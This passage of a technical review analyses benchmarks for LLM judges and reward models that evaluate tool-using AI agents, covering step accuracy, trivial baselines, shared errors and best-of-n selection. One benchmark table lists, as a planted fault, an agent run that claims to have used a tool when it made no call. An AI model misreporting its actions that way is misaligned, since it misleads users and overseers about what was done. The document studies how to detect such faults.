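| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
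| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 72.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 58.9% | 44.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.4% | 42.1% |

Gemini's step accuracy of 81.6% is about 2.5 points below that of the people who relabelled 100 runs without suggestions, who matched the final labels on 84.06% of the steps. The benchmark may therefore have little room left to distinguish between good judges on step accuracy. The gap to a perfect score is larger on first-error accuracy, where even Gemini gets a third of the runs wrong, but there is no human figure for comparison.

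Fan and colleagues broke down the answers of Gemini and of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the best open-source judge, and found that both labelled steps correct (+1) too often, Qwen more so. Neutral steps were the hardest for both, and when the judges got one wrong, they usually called it correct. This is partly because the value of a neutral step often depends on what happens later. Until the run continues, a search that finds a useful page looks the same as one whose results the assistant never uses, so a judge that must avoid hindsight can't easily tell them apart.

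A judge that leans towards "correct" loses little step accuracy, because most steps are correct. Based on the published run lengths and label shares, a judge that gave every step +1 would score roughly 63%. Eight of the 20 judges score 60% or less. On the BFCL runs, where errors are rarer, giving every step +1 would score about 77%, and only three judges do better. GPT-5.2 with reasoning gets 64.9% there. A judge that approved every step would never find an error, so a step accuracy of 70% on BFCL is, by itself, very little evidence that a judge can find errors.

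First-error accuracy is harder to inflate in this way, but a judge that approves everything is still right on every run without an error. This may be why Llama-3.2-3B, the weakest judge on steps, scores slightly higher on first errors (37.5%) than on steps (35.3%).

Reasoning before answering helps most with locating the error. On BFCL, it raised Gemini's first-error accuracy from 40.8% to 64.0%, but its step accuracy by only 4.2 points. However, GPT-5.2-Chat located the first error in BFCL runs more often (58.0%) than GPT-5.2 with reasoning (44.4%). Fan and colleagues suspect that tuning for conversation helps with multi-turn tasks.

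On the longest quarter of runs from each source, the judges' step accuracy fell by 3.8 to 13.5 points and their first-error accuracy by 10.8 to 21.7 points. The mistakes they missed included small factual errors and policy breaches in long texts. They also marked correct steps as wrong because they applied a rule too strictly or applied one that didn't exist.

Judges that label steps well also tend to be right about whether the whole task succeeded, with a correlation of 0.81 across the 20 models. Step labels improved best-of-8 selection when combined with a verdict on the outcome.

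### Why weak assistants can look better per step

The same labels can also be used to rate the assistants that produced the runs, but these ratings can be misleading. Qwen3-4B completed the fewest tasks of the five assistants, yet its share of correct steps was relatively high. Fan and colleagues found that it tended to stop early on difficult tasks, before making more wrong steps.

Suppose two assistants fail the same task. Both take two correct steps and then make the same mistake. One stops there, so two of its three steps are correct, or 67%. The other takes seven more steps that depend on the mistake, so two of its ten steps are correct, or 20%. Neither did better work, but the one that quit scores more than three times as high because the rule counts later steps that depend on a mistake as incorrect.

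A developer who compares assistants by their average step label would therefore favour the one that gives up. Comparing them by where the first error occurs avoids this, since both went wrong at step 3.

### Finding the decisive mistake

In a related test, a model must identify the step responsible for a known failure. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on this task, using 126 failed runs from an earlier collection, Who&When. People had marked one decisive mistake in each run.

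GPT-5.5 did best, naming the right step in 45.2% of the runs, against 11.9% for random choice. The best method that used only the structure of the run, without a language model, reached 21.1%. Two later releases, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, were tested outside the main comparison. They scored between 45.2% and 50.0% over repeated attempts, so they still missed the right step at least half the time.

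With 126 runs, the margin of error is about nine points either way, so the differences between GPT-5.5 and the next three models are too small to rank them. The judges also received at most 1,500 characters of each step, so the evidence for some mistakes may have been cut off. The score isn't comparable with Gemini's 65.8%, because every run here contains an error and the target is the mistake that made the run fail, which may not be the first.

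Zhao and colleagues also found a flaw in their own data for another part of CatchBench, where the task is to identify tools that an assistant has permission to use but doesn't need. In one of the six data sources for this task, the needed tool always comes first in the list. A rule that ignores the tool names, keeps the first tool and flags the rest is therefore always right on that source.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) raises the same concern about benchmarks that ask who or what caused a failure. A high score should mean that the judge checked the suspect step against the rest of the run, but a judge can also get one by relying on surface clues. In Aegis, a benchmark in which the judge has to name the faulty agents in a team, blaming every agent earns the same F1 score as GPT-4.1. (F1 combines the share of faulty agents that the judge names with the share of named agents that are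 faulty.) When the judge has to name exactly the right set of agents, blaming everyone scores 19 points lower than GPT-4.1. Scores reported without a trivial baseline, like the step accuracy above, are hard to interpret.

To continue after a mistake, an assistant also has to decide how to recover. ToolPRMBench leaves out this decision, but *ParaRecover* (2026) includes it: the model has to find the wrong step in a run with parallel tool calls, then decide how to recover.

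### Choosing the better of two whole runs

For best-of-n, a developer only needs to know which run is better, not where a run went wrong. Wang, Hu and colleagues test whether judges can pick the better run in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, using Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark released in April 2026 that has 1,171 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair start from the same request and tools, and the judge sees every call and result.

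| Type of task | Pairs | Typical fault in the worse run |
|---|---|---|
| planning with several tools | 484 | repeats calls, finishes only part of the task |
| recovery from tool errors | 361 | retries a failed call without changing it |
| no suitable tool | 275 | claims to have used a tool when it made no call |
| requests to refuse | 51 | helps with a harmful request |

About 70% of the runs are ordinary attempts by language models. The rest contain planted faults. In some, a program inserted an error, such as a dropped budget limit. In others, a language model took a good run and changed only the assistant's text. Pairing the original run with the altered one tests whether the judge compares the assistant's words with the tool results, but not whether it can judge tool calls, because both runs contain the same calls.

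A panel of language models scored each run from 1 to 5, and the team paired runs with different scores. The team kept only the pairs for which a separate, direct comparison of the two runs agreed with the scores. Two people then independently chose the better run in each of 291 pairs. Their agreement with each other, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.71 for planning to 0.86 for refusals. These figures don't measure how often people agreed with the panel, which would reveal errors in the labels.

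Like ToolComp, the benchmark gives half a point to a judge that is right in only one order, so LLM judges and scalar models can be compared directly. The table shows six of the 21 models, and its last column gives the average over all seven groups of tasks.

| Model | Type | Hard multi-turn planning | Recovery | Refusals | No suitable tool | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | LLM judge | 68.8 | 73.8 | 55.9 | 63.7 | 70.0 |
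| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | scalar | 65.0 | 69.8 | 58.5 | 66.9 | 69.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | LLM judge | 47.5 | 67.3 | 78.4 | 75.6 | 69.1 |
| GPT-5 | LLM judge | 45.8 | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.7 | 68.5 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | scalar | 66.2 | 67.1 | 54.9 | 62.9 | 67.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3-8B) | scalar | 61.4 | 75.4 | 56.9 | 65.5 | 66.5 |

Under the same rules, neither LLM judges nor scalar reward models are clearly better. The best LLM judge leads the best scalar model by less than a point, and InternLM2-Reward, a scalar model with 7 billion parameters, is within two points of GPT-5. Scalar models do well on recovery, and Wang and colleagues think explicit error messages help them there. On refusals, scalar models score between 49.0% and 58.5%, which is indistinguishable from guessing with only 51 pairs.

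GPT-5 scores highest of all the models on refusals but only 45.8% on hard multi-turn planning. With 73 planning pairs, that score is consistent with guessing, but it is still poor for a model of its size. The labels may have helped GPT-5 on refusals. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro labelled the runs, and close relatives of those two models lead on refusals and on tasks with no suitable tool. Similar preferences could explain some of that lead, but hardly all of it, since a large Qwen3 model also reaches 78.9% on refusals.

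Wang and colleagues describe several tendencies behind the errors. Judges often preferred an assistant that made needless tool calls to one that simply answered the question. They gave credit for a retry even when it repeated exactly the call that had just failed. They also missed changes to the user's request. If a traveller asks for a hotel in May and then switches to June, a weak judge may prefer a run that booked May without any errors along the way. In long conversations, judges could miss a harmful reply at the end if it followed a series of helpful ones.

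The evidence on length is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. Wang and colleagues report that accuracy drops sharply above 32,000 tokens, to below chance for several LLM judges, which have to read both runs at once. But the longest single run has 29,622 tokens, and the average is below 6,600 in every group, so very few pairs can be that long. When length is measured in turns, LLM judges do better on longer runs, averaging 60.2% on runs of up to five turns and 65.8% on runs of more than 30. Scalar models fall from 56.8% to 52.0% between the same two groups. Scalar models seem to have more trouble with many turns, while judges that compare two runs side by side may have trouble with the amount of text.

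### Verdicts on success and side effects

The simplest question about a finished run is whether it did what the user wanted. Lù and Kazemnejad (2025) put this question to LLM judges in *AgentRewardBench*, which they describe as the first benchmark to test such judges on web agents (agents that operate websites for a user). Experts reviewed 1,302 runs and recorded whether each one succeeded, and whether it had side effects or repeated itself. Side effects need a separate question because an agent can buy the right book and also sign the user up for a newsletter. Compared with the experts' verdicts, the rule-based checks in common web benchmarks reported too few successes, which was an argument for using LLM judges instead.

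More recent evidence, by contrast, favors programs over LLM judges when the program can read the state directly. In *OpenComputer* (2026), people reviewed 120 finished runs by agents that operate desktop software. An LLM judge agreed with them on 95 runs (79%), and a program written for each task agreed on 113 (94%). The programs could read the exact state of the application, while the judge saw only part of a terminal window and had to infer the rest. The programs were part of the project, so its developers had good reason to refine them. The judges in *CUARewardBench* (2025), an earlier test of whole runs and single steps, also have a limited view, with one screenshot per step.

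The judge in *OpenComputer* was much better at judging individual checklist items than whole runs. It agreed with people on 92.2% of the items, but one wrong item can reverse the verdict on a run. If a checklist had three items and the judge's errors were independent, it would get all three right only 78% of the time.

Plain accuracy also overstates how good lenient judges are at this level. *SkillTV-Bench* (2026), a collection of 681 runs with pass or fail labels, therefore also reports balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on successful runs and on failed ones. A judge that passes every run scores 50% on this measure, regardless of how many runs succeeded.

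## Does a model that calls tools well also judge them well?

A developer looking for an LLM judge may find that BFCL has ranked the newest models but no reward benchmark has tested them. The model that ranks highest on BFCL may not be the best judge. As Patil and colleagues describe it, BFCL measures how well a model calls functions in response to a user's request, not whether it would notice a mistake in another model's call.

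Researchers call the difference between the two abilities the generation-verification gap. The term usually means that a model checks answers better than it produces them, but the gap can also disappear or reverse.

### Why judging can be easier

An assistant has to find the right call among many. If it has ten tools, and each takes four arguments with ten plausible values apiece, there are 100,000 possible calls. A judge in a pairwise test has only two calls to compare, and it can focus on where they differ. Candidates A and C in the weather example differ only in the unit for New York, so the judge can ignore the function names and the cities.

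This advantage raises scores even if the judge is no better than the caller at any single decision. Suppose a model can work out the right answer to 95% of decisions, and a call takes five (the function and four arguments). Ignoring lucky guesses, it will get the whole call right 77% of the time (0.95⁵). If it instead compares two calls that differ in one decision, and picks at random when it can't work out the answer, it will be right 97.5% of the time. A pairwise accuracy above a model's BFCL score is therefore no evidence that the model is a good judge.

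A judge can also use the schema to find some faults, such as a missing required parameter, without knowing the right call.

In theory, checking reasoning should be easier than producing it. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes reasoning as a path from a starting point to a conclusion. Generating means finding a valid path, while verifying means checking each step of a given path, which takes much less computation.

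*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves a related result for implicit reward models, which score an output by how much more probable training has made it. Raising the probability of correct outputs by a constant factor is enough for such a model to rank them above incorrect ones. If a correct output starts with a probability of one in a billion, a twentyfold increase still leaves it at one in 50 million, so the model can recognise the output but will almost never produce it. In the paper's experiment, implicit reward models built on Pythia-1B, a small language model, learned to verify Hamiltonian cycles (routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start) without learning to generate them.

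### Why judging can be harder

An assistant that doesn't know an order number can look it up, but a judge usually has only the record of the run, which may leave out information the judge needs. In TRBench-BFCL's multi-turn pairs, for example, the two outputs contain calls without their results.

The wrong calls in a benchmark are also mistakes that language models made, and a strong model's mistakes may look right to other strong models. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had each of its judges evaluate responses from every generator, and found that stronger generators' errors were harder to detect. Weak generators often contradicted themselves, while strong ones made an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reasoned consistently from it. Generator strength had less effect on whether judges recognised correct responses.

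This selection matters because a judge's average skill doesn't determine how it will do on another model's failures. Suppose the judge and the other model each get 80% of requests right. The judge would make the right call on 80% of the requests the other model failed if their errors are unrelated, but on none of them if both models fail the same requests.

Checking may also offer little advantage on questions of fact. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, the advantage comes from long chains of reasoning, but a tool call can depend on a single fact, such as an airport's code. A model that has learned the wrong code will use it in its own calls and also approve calls that contain it.

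The evidence on facts is mixed. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found a reliable gap in controlled experiments with invented facts, but only within a certain range of exposure to the training data. It also cites an earlier study that found no gap for Qwen-2 on a set of factual questions, and another that documents cases where models generated better than they verified.

### Measuring the gap

*Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems. For each solution, it used human labels to compare the share of steps the model wrote correctly with the share it judged accurately. All three models scored higher at judging steps than at writing them on all but a few problems. *Hard2Verify* takes this as a sign that a judge may not need to be as capable as the model it checks.

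The result is weaker than it looks. If 70% of the steps in a solution are correct, a judge that approves every step also scores 70%, so a higher score shows only that the judge does better than that. If 20% of the steps are correct, random guessing scores 50%, so the comparison strongly favors judging on the worst solutions.

For tool calls, the closest evidence comes from a self-correction test in the TRBench-BFCL paper. Li and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 make calls for 823 tasks from ACEBench, another test of tool use. A second model criticised each response, and the first model then revised it. With the team's trained ToolRM as the critic, accuracy rose by 11.4 points. ToolRM beat its untrained base model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, by only 2.0 points, so an untrained critic no larger than the caller produced most of the gain.

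This suggests that a model can find faults in calls by another model of its size. But the untrained critic wrote 3,211 tokens on average, and the caller wasn't a reasoning model, so the extra reasoning may have helped more than the switch from calling to judging. To separate the two effects, the team would also have to test the reasoning model as the caller. ToolRM's main advantage over the untrained critic was that it needed only 1,111 tokens.

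### Comparing ranks

Few models have published scores for both abilities. The table uses AgentProcessBench, where judges label every step of a finished run, to compare the models that have both.

| Model | Result as a caller | Step accuracy as a judge | First-error accuracy as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 56.7% on BFCL | 72.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | at most 56.2% on BFCL | 71.0% | 57.5% |
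| DeepSeek-V3.2, without reasoning | best of the last three rows on AgentProcessBench's tasks | 71.4% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | second of the three | 65.0% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | third of the three | 58.9% | 44.4% |

The BFCL figures are from the leaderboard of 12 April 2026, as reported by LLM Reference, a website that collects benchmark scores. The DeepSeek entry is for an experimental version, V3.2-Exp. GPT-5.2 ranks below an entry with 56.2%, so its score is at most 56.2%. The last three models are among the five that Fan and colleagues ran to produce AgentProcessBench, so the same tasks provide a second comparison.

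In both groups, the models that call tools better also judge steps better. But the two rankings would match by chance half the time with two models, and one time in six with three. The first comparison also depends on the version of GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2-Chat, a version tuned for conversation, has a step accuracy of 74.8%, which would put it ahead of DeepSeek. The two Qwen models swap places on first errors, although the difference is five runs out of 1,000.

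TRBench-BFCL gives less reason to expect a model's rank as a caller to match its rank as a judge. Li and colleagues took rejected calls from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro because both were among the top callers on BFCL. As judges, they chose correctly on 59.0% and 59.9% of all pairs. An untrained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 reached 59.7%, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking, with almost 60 times as many parameters, reached 60.6%. The margin of error is just under two points either way, so the results don't show which of the four judges best. GPT-4o and Gemini showed no visible advantage over the small Qwen model, although both had to judge some of their own mistakes.

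The two abilities do seem to be related across types of task. The next table compares DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's calls with the verdicts of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3:

| Type of task | Correct calls on BFCL (V3.2-Exp) | Correct verdicts on TRBench-BFCL (V3) |
|---|---|---|
| single-turn, prepared by BFCL's developers | 85.5% | 85.3% |
| single-turn, submitted by users | 76.0% | 55.5% |
| multi-turn | 44.9% | 37.2% |

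The percentages in the two columns aren't on the same scale, because a verdict counts only if the judge is right in both presentation orders. Both columns still show the same order of difficulty, perhaps because ambiguous requests and long tasks are hard for both callers and judges. Faulty reference answers could also produce this pattern. When BFCL's checker rejects a valid call, the caller loses a point, and the error can later count against a good judge.

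### What small trained judges add

IBM's and the Qwen team's small ToolRM models both beat much larger general judges, at least on their developers' own benchmarks. This suggests that judging tool calls well doesn't depend mainly on general ability.

Developers can train the two abilities separately, even from the same data, as *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) shows. In generation training, the model receives a question, and a program rewards answers that match the reference. In verification training, the model receives the question and one of its own earlier answers, and the program rewards it for correctly stating whether that answer is right. A hotel request with a reference booking could be used for either kind of training.

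Training on a small amount of judging data can make a model a much more accurate judge. Fan and colleagues trained a model on 800 of AgentProcessBench's 1,000 runs, with step accuracy as the reward. Its step accuracy on the other 200 runs rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. The first figure is below the roughly 63% that a judge would get by approving every step, so some of the improvement may come from learning how common each label is. Also, unless the team kept each task's five runs together when splitting the data, the model had already trained on many of the test tasks.

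Small judges lose much of this advantage on unfamiliar tools. On the two parts of ToolPRMBench that its main training data didn't cover, all three commercial judges beat the best of the trained judges. General ability seems to matter more on unfamiliar tools, which is a reason to use a strong general model when an assistant's tools change often.

### Self-preference and shared errors

A judge may favour outputs from its own model or model family, for example because it prefers familiar wording. This is called self-preference. A judge can also approve a wrong call because it would have made the same mistake. Such shared errors can occur between models from different companies if they learned the same wrong fact or habit.

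A single tool call gives a model fewer cues for recognising and preferring its own output than a paragraph of prose does. Two calls with the same function and values can differ in little besides date format, argument order and whether they state a default. Shared errors are the greater concern for single calls, because they affect the values. In whole runs, where the assistant also writes messages to the user, both self-preference and shared errors could matter.

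TRBench-BFCL can't show how large either effect is. Its general judges come from the GPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families, all of which also supplied rejected calls. The published results don't separate the pairs by the model that made the rejected call.

A rough calculation shows that the effect could matter. If the seven source models contributed equally, each supplied about 14% of the pairs. A judge that was 20 percentage points less accurate on its own mistakes would then lose about three points overall. Two of the seven models, GPT-4o and o1, are from OpenAI, so GPT-4o would lose about six points if the same penalty applied to both. The best and worst of the ten general judges are only six points apart.

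InternLM2-Reward scored higher than all ten, and no model in its family generated any of the rejected calls. Shared errors could explain this result, but InternLM2-Reward also benefited from the easier scoring rule because it's a scalar model.

### Could shared errors push a judge below chance?

Shared errors could make a judge choose the wrong call systematically. Let c be the share of pairs on which the judge would have made the correct call itself, and w the share on which it would have made the rejected one. If it prefers whichever call it would have made, and guesses on the remaining pairs, its expected accuracy is

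$$a = c + \frac{1 - c - w}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{c - w}{2}$$

Accuracy falls below 50% when w is larger than c. This can happen even with a model that makes the right call on most requests, because the benchmark contains only requests that some other model failed.

The multi-turn scores on TRBench-BFCL don't need this explanation, since they are above the 25% that a guessing LLM judge would get. The BFCL part of ToolPRMBench is the real puzzle. The table shows how far w would have to exceed c to produce the scores there:

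| Judge | Accuracy on ToolPRMBench's BFCL pairs | Required excess of shared errors (w − c) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.9% | 8 points |
| GPT-5 | 44.1% | 12 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.8% | 18 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.1% | 40 points |

With only 111 pairs, guessing could nearly explain the three commercial judges' scores, but it could hardly explain Qwen3-4B's. If Qwen3-4B always gave a valid answer, it chose the rejected action on about 70% of pairs, so reversing its verdicts would give about 70% accuracy.

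The four Qwen3 models average 34.3% on these pairs. The three Llama models average 43.6%, as do the three commercial judges. We would expect this gap if Qwen models had made many of the rejected actions. But the ToolPRMBench paper doesn't name the models that made them, and with so few pairs the nine-point difference could be partly chance.

There's also evidence against shared errors as a general explanation. The ToolSandbox pairs in the same benchmark also include mistakes from failed runs by language models, and GPT-5 judged 83.7% of those correctly. If shared errors caused the low BFCL scores, something about BFCL must make them unusually common, such as its file system, in which cp doesn't accept full paths. Wrong labels and information missing from the history are also possible causes.

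### An experiment that would decide it

The most direct test would give the same pairs to judges from families that didn't make the rejected calls. Comparing average scores wouldn't be enough, because one judge may simply be better than another, or one family's mistakes may be easier to spot. A design with two families can remove both differences. The numbers here are invented:

| Judge | Mistakes made by family X | Mistakes made by family Y |
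|---|---|---|
| from family X | 45% | 70% |
| from family Y | 65% | 60% |

The two scores for judging the other family's mistakes add up to 135, and the two for judging the same family's mistakes add up to 105. Each judge and each set of mistakes appears once in each sum, so differences in skill and difficulty cancel out. The sums differ by 30 points across two judges, so judges score an average of 15 points lower on their own family's mistakes.

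Two additions would make the result easier to interpret. First, a program could rewrite both calls in the same format before the judge receives them. If the 15 points disappeared, the cause would be self-preference based on format, and if they remained, shared errors would be more likely. Second, each judge could make the next call itself from the same history, which would measure c and w directly. This would matter if judges from every family fell below 50%, because the two-family comparison can't detect an error common to all families. If the judges usually made the correct call themselves but still chose the rejected one, shared errors couldn't be the reason.

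Some of the data may already exist for ToolPRMBench. When a model labelled the failed runs on BFCL tasks, its input included a field for the name of the model that made the calls. But detecting a ten-point difference reliably takes about 400 pairs in each group, and the BFCL part has only 354 pairs in total. TRBench-BFCL would be a better place to start because it has 2,983 pairs from seven named models, or about 426 per model if they contributed equally. The test would need at least one LLM judge from outside those models' families, such as Kimi.

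## Does a higher benchmark score lead to better selection?

Most of the benchmarks above have a reward model choose between two outputs. In best-of-n it has to choose among 8, 16 or 32, so selection accuracy can be much lower than pairwise accuracy. A reward model that is right on 90% of pairs may find the one correct call among 32 candidates only about 42% of the time.

### From two candidates to 32

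The 42% comes from a simple model of the scores. Suppose that the scores of wrong calls follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the scores of correct calls follow the same distribution moved up by d. The difference between a correct and a wrong score then has mean d and standard deviation √2, so the pairwise accuracy is

$$a = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

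where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. For a = 0.90, d/√2 is 1.28 and d is 1.81.

Now let the correct call score d + t, where t is its random part. Any one wrong call scores lower with probability Φ(d + t), and all n − 1 of them do with probability Φ(d + t)ⁿ⁻¹. Averaging over t, with φ as the normal density, gives the chance that best-of-n picks the correct call:

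$$P_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(t)\,\Phi(t+d)^{\,n-1}\,dt$$

With n = 2 this gives the pairwise accuracy again. With n = 32 and d = 1.81 it gives 0.42.

| Pairwise accuracy | 4 candidates | 8 candidates | 16 candidates | 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 25% | 13% | 6% | 3% |
| 80% | 61% | 45% | 32% | 22% |
| 90% | 78% | 65% | 53% | 42% |
| 95% | 88% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
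| 99% | 97% | 95% | 91% | 87% |

Multiplying 0.9 by itself 31 times gives only 4%, which is too low here because all 31 comparisons involve the same correct call. If that call scores well, it beats nearly all the other candidates, and if it scores badly, it probably loses to several.

The table assumes one correct call however many candidates there are, but larger samples usually contain more correct calls. If k of the n candidates are correct, the chance of picking one of them is

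$$P_{n,k} = k\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(t)\,\Phi(t)^{\,k-1}\,\Phi(t+d)^{\,n-k}\,dt$$

For a reward model with 90% pairwise accuracy and 32 candidates, the results are:

| Correct candidates among 32 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks a correct one | 42% | 64% | 83% | 95% | 99% |
| Random choice picks a correct one | 3% | 6% | 13% | 25% | 50% |

More candidates can therefore help. If a quarter of a language model's calls are correct, the chance of picking a correct one rises from 78% with 4 candidates to 86% with 8, 91% with 16 and 95% with 32.

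Real scores needn't follow this model, and reward models with the same pairwise accuracy can differ widely in how often they select the correct call. A reward model that is always right on 80% of requests and guesses on the rest also has a pairwise accuracy of 90%, and it would find a single correct call among 32 about 81% of the time. Another reward model might judge correctly except when a wrong call contains a particular fault, which it always prefers to the correct call. If one wrong call in ten has that fault, its pairwise accuracy is again 90%, but it would find the correct call among 32 only about 4% of the time, because all 31 wrong calls would have to be free of the fault.

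Repeated candidates make selection easier for the reward model. If 31 candidates contain the same wrong call, a scalar model gives them all the same score, so the correct call only has to score higher than that one wrong call. The difficulty of selection therefore depends more on the number of different calls than on the number of samples.

Selection also can't improve the result on a request when the candidates are all right or all wrong. Suppose a language model generates 32 candidates for each of 100 requests. All the candidates are right on 60 requests, and all are wrong on 20. On another 10, one candidate is right, and on the last 10, half are.

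| Reward model's pairwise accuracy | Requests with a correct pick, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 65 |
| 80% | 72 |
| 90% | 74 |
| 95% | 76 |
| 100% | 80 |

Raising the benchmark score from 80% to 90% adds only two or three correct results here. Reward models with very different benchmark scores can easily perform almost equally well in use.

### Do the benchmarks rank reward models correctly?

A benchmark can still be useful if the reward models that score higher on it also select better. *ToolRM* tests this for FC-RewardBench with 11 reward models, of which eight are general and three are IBM's own. On five tool-calling benchmarks, each reward model chose among 32 candidate responses from each of six language models. The correlation between a reward model's FC-RewardBench score and its best-of-32 results averaged 0.84 overall, and the averages for individual language models ranged from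 0.62 to 0.94. IBM's researchers conclude that FC-RewardBench is a reliable substitute for the full selection tests and takes less computation.

Some of that correlation may only reflect the difference between IBM's models, which trained on tool calls, and the eight that didn't. Suppose that within each of these two groups, the benchmark score has nothing to do with selection, but that IBM's models lead by D standard deviations on both measures. The correlation over all 11 models is then

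$$r = \frac{cD^2}{1+cD^2}, \qquad c = \frac{3}{11}\times\frac{8}{11} \approx 0.198$$

If the correlation of 0.84 came only from two tight clusters, IBM's models and the general models, IBM's models would have to lead by about 5.1 standard deviations. That would be about 31 points if the general models' scores had a standard deviation of six points. IBM's researchers describe the general models' results as inconsistent, with some much better than others, so two tight clusters probably aren't the whole explanation.

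The gap between general reward models and those trained on tool calls could account for much of the overall correlation. If one group led the other by three standard deviations, a correlation of 0.55 within each group would be enough to produce 0.84 overall. The benchmark score would then be a much weaker guide than 0.84 suggests for a developer choosing between two general models, or between two trained on tool calls. Reporting the correlation for the general models alone would show whether this is so, but only roughly, because there are just eight of them.

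The test also covered only 11 reward models. With so few, the 95% confidence interval for a single correlation of 0.84 runs from about 0.48 to 0.96. Averaging the correlations from the 30 combinations of language model and benchmark removes little of this uncertainty, because they all use the same 11 reward models. The test left out the six LLM judges that IBM had scored on FC-RewardBench.

Li and colleagues ran a similar check in the paper on ToolPRMBench, whose pairs each cover a single step in a task. They used different models to guide best-of-8 selection on two of the benchmark's four sources, GTA and BFCL, and report a strong positive correlation between ToolPRMBench accuracy and the improvement from selection. The GTA evidence is probably stronger, because the 17 models' scores on its pairs range widely, from 29.7% to 91.5%. On the BFCL pairs, 16 of the models score between 30.1% and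 57.7%, and the team's own ToolPRM-GRPO scores 86.4%. One outlier like this can produce a strong correlation even if the benchmark can't rank the other models. ToolPRM-GRPO was also trained on BFCL pairs, which could have raised both its benchmark score and its improvement from selection.

A high correlation also doesn't show that selection is worthwhile. The correlation would stay the same if every reward model's selections scored ten points lower, so a developer needs to know how much selection improves results.

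### How large the gains are

In IBM's tests, small language models gained the most from selection. On five benchmarks other than BFCL, Qwen3-0.6B averaged 39.5% with greedy decoding, which produces a single output by taking the most probable token at each step. When IBM's 14-billion-parameter ToolRM chose among 32 sampled outputs, the average rose to 64.4%. This is slightly higher than the greedy-decoding averages of Qwen3-32B (63.8%) and the 70-billion-parameter xLAM-2 (63.6%).

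The "25%" improvement in the paper's abstract is the gain of 24.9 percentage points by the smallest model tested. Qwen3-8B gained 6.8 points and reached 70.5%, and the 32-billion-parameter xLAM-2 gained 2.1 points.

Small models probably gain more because their samples vary more. A small model often makes a correct call in some of its 32 attempts even when its greedy output is wrong. If a large model misunderstands a request, it may make the same mistake in all 32, so the reward model has no correct call to select.

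These five benchmarks count an output as correct only if its function names and argument values exactly match the reference. ToolRM learned from pairs labelled in the same way, so it may also have picked calls that stated default values or wrote values the way the references do. The available evidence suggests this effect is small. In the single-turn part of BFCL, selection reduced Qwen3-1.7B's errors by a net 169, and missing optional parameters accounted for only 10 of these.

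The comparison with larger models also leaves out the computing resources used. Qwen3-0.6B has to produce 32 outputs, and a reward model more than 20 times its size has to score them, so this is not the performance of a 0.6-billion-parameter system. The two models together still take up less memory than Qwen3-32B, and the reward model can process the tool descriptions once and reuse the result for all 32 candidates.

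The Qwen team's results show that a large benchmark lead can bring only a small gain in selection. Li and colleagues tested best-of-n with the same language model, 823 ACEBench tasks and two judges (trained and untrained) as in their self-correction test. Training had raised the judge's TRBench-BFCL score by 14.3 points. In best-of-16, selecting with the trained judge scored only 1.3 points higher than selecting with the untrained one, a difference of about 11 tasks. The trained judge's gain over no selection was 3.2 points, compared with about 1.9 for the untrained judge.

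This is roughly what we would expect from the example with 100 requests. TRBench-BFCL's strict scoring rule may also have widened the gap between the judges. The ACEBench test included only two judges, so it can't establish a general relationship between benchmark scores and selection.

### When selection makes results worse

The BFCL table in *ToolRM* contains losses, although the paper describes the gains as consistent across benchmarks and model families. The next table shows the change in percentage points from greedy decoding to best-of-32 with the 14-billion-parameter ToolRM.

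| Language model | Single-turn, prepared by BFCL's developers | Single-turn, submitted by users | Multi-turn | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +9.6 | +8.7 | +3.9 | +5.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | +3.3 | +2.9 | +5.1 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | +3.0 | +1.4 | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| xLAM-2-1B | +6.5 | +6.2 | −0.9 | +3.2 |
| xLAM-2-8B | +3.4 | +4.7 | −5.4 | +1.4 |
| xLAM-2-32B | +0.9 | +2.1 | −2.0 | +0.2 |

All four xLAM-2 models in the full BFCL table got worse on multi-turn tasks. The 8-billion-parameter model lost the most, falling from 67.0% to 61.6%. BFCL has 800 multi-turn tasks, so it solved 43 fewer, too many to attribute to chance. The other three losses are small enough that they could be noise.

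Two of the Qwen3 models also scored lower with the 7-billion-parameter ToolRM. Qwen3-32B fell by 3.0 points on multi-turn tasks and 0.9 overall, and Qwen3-14B fell by 1.3 and 0.3, respectively.

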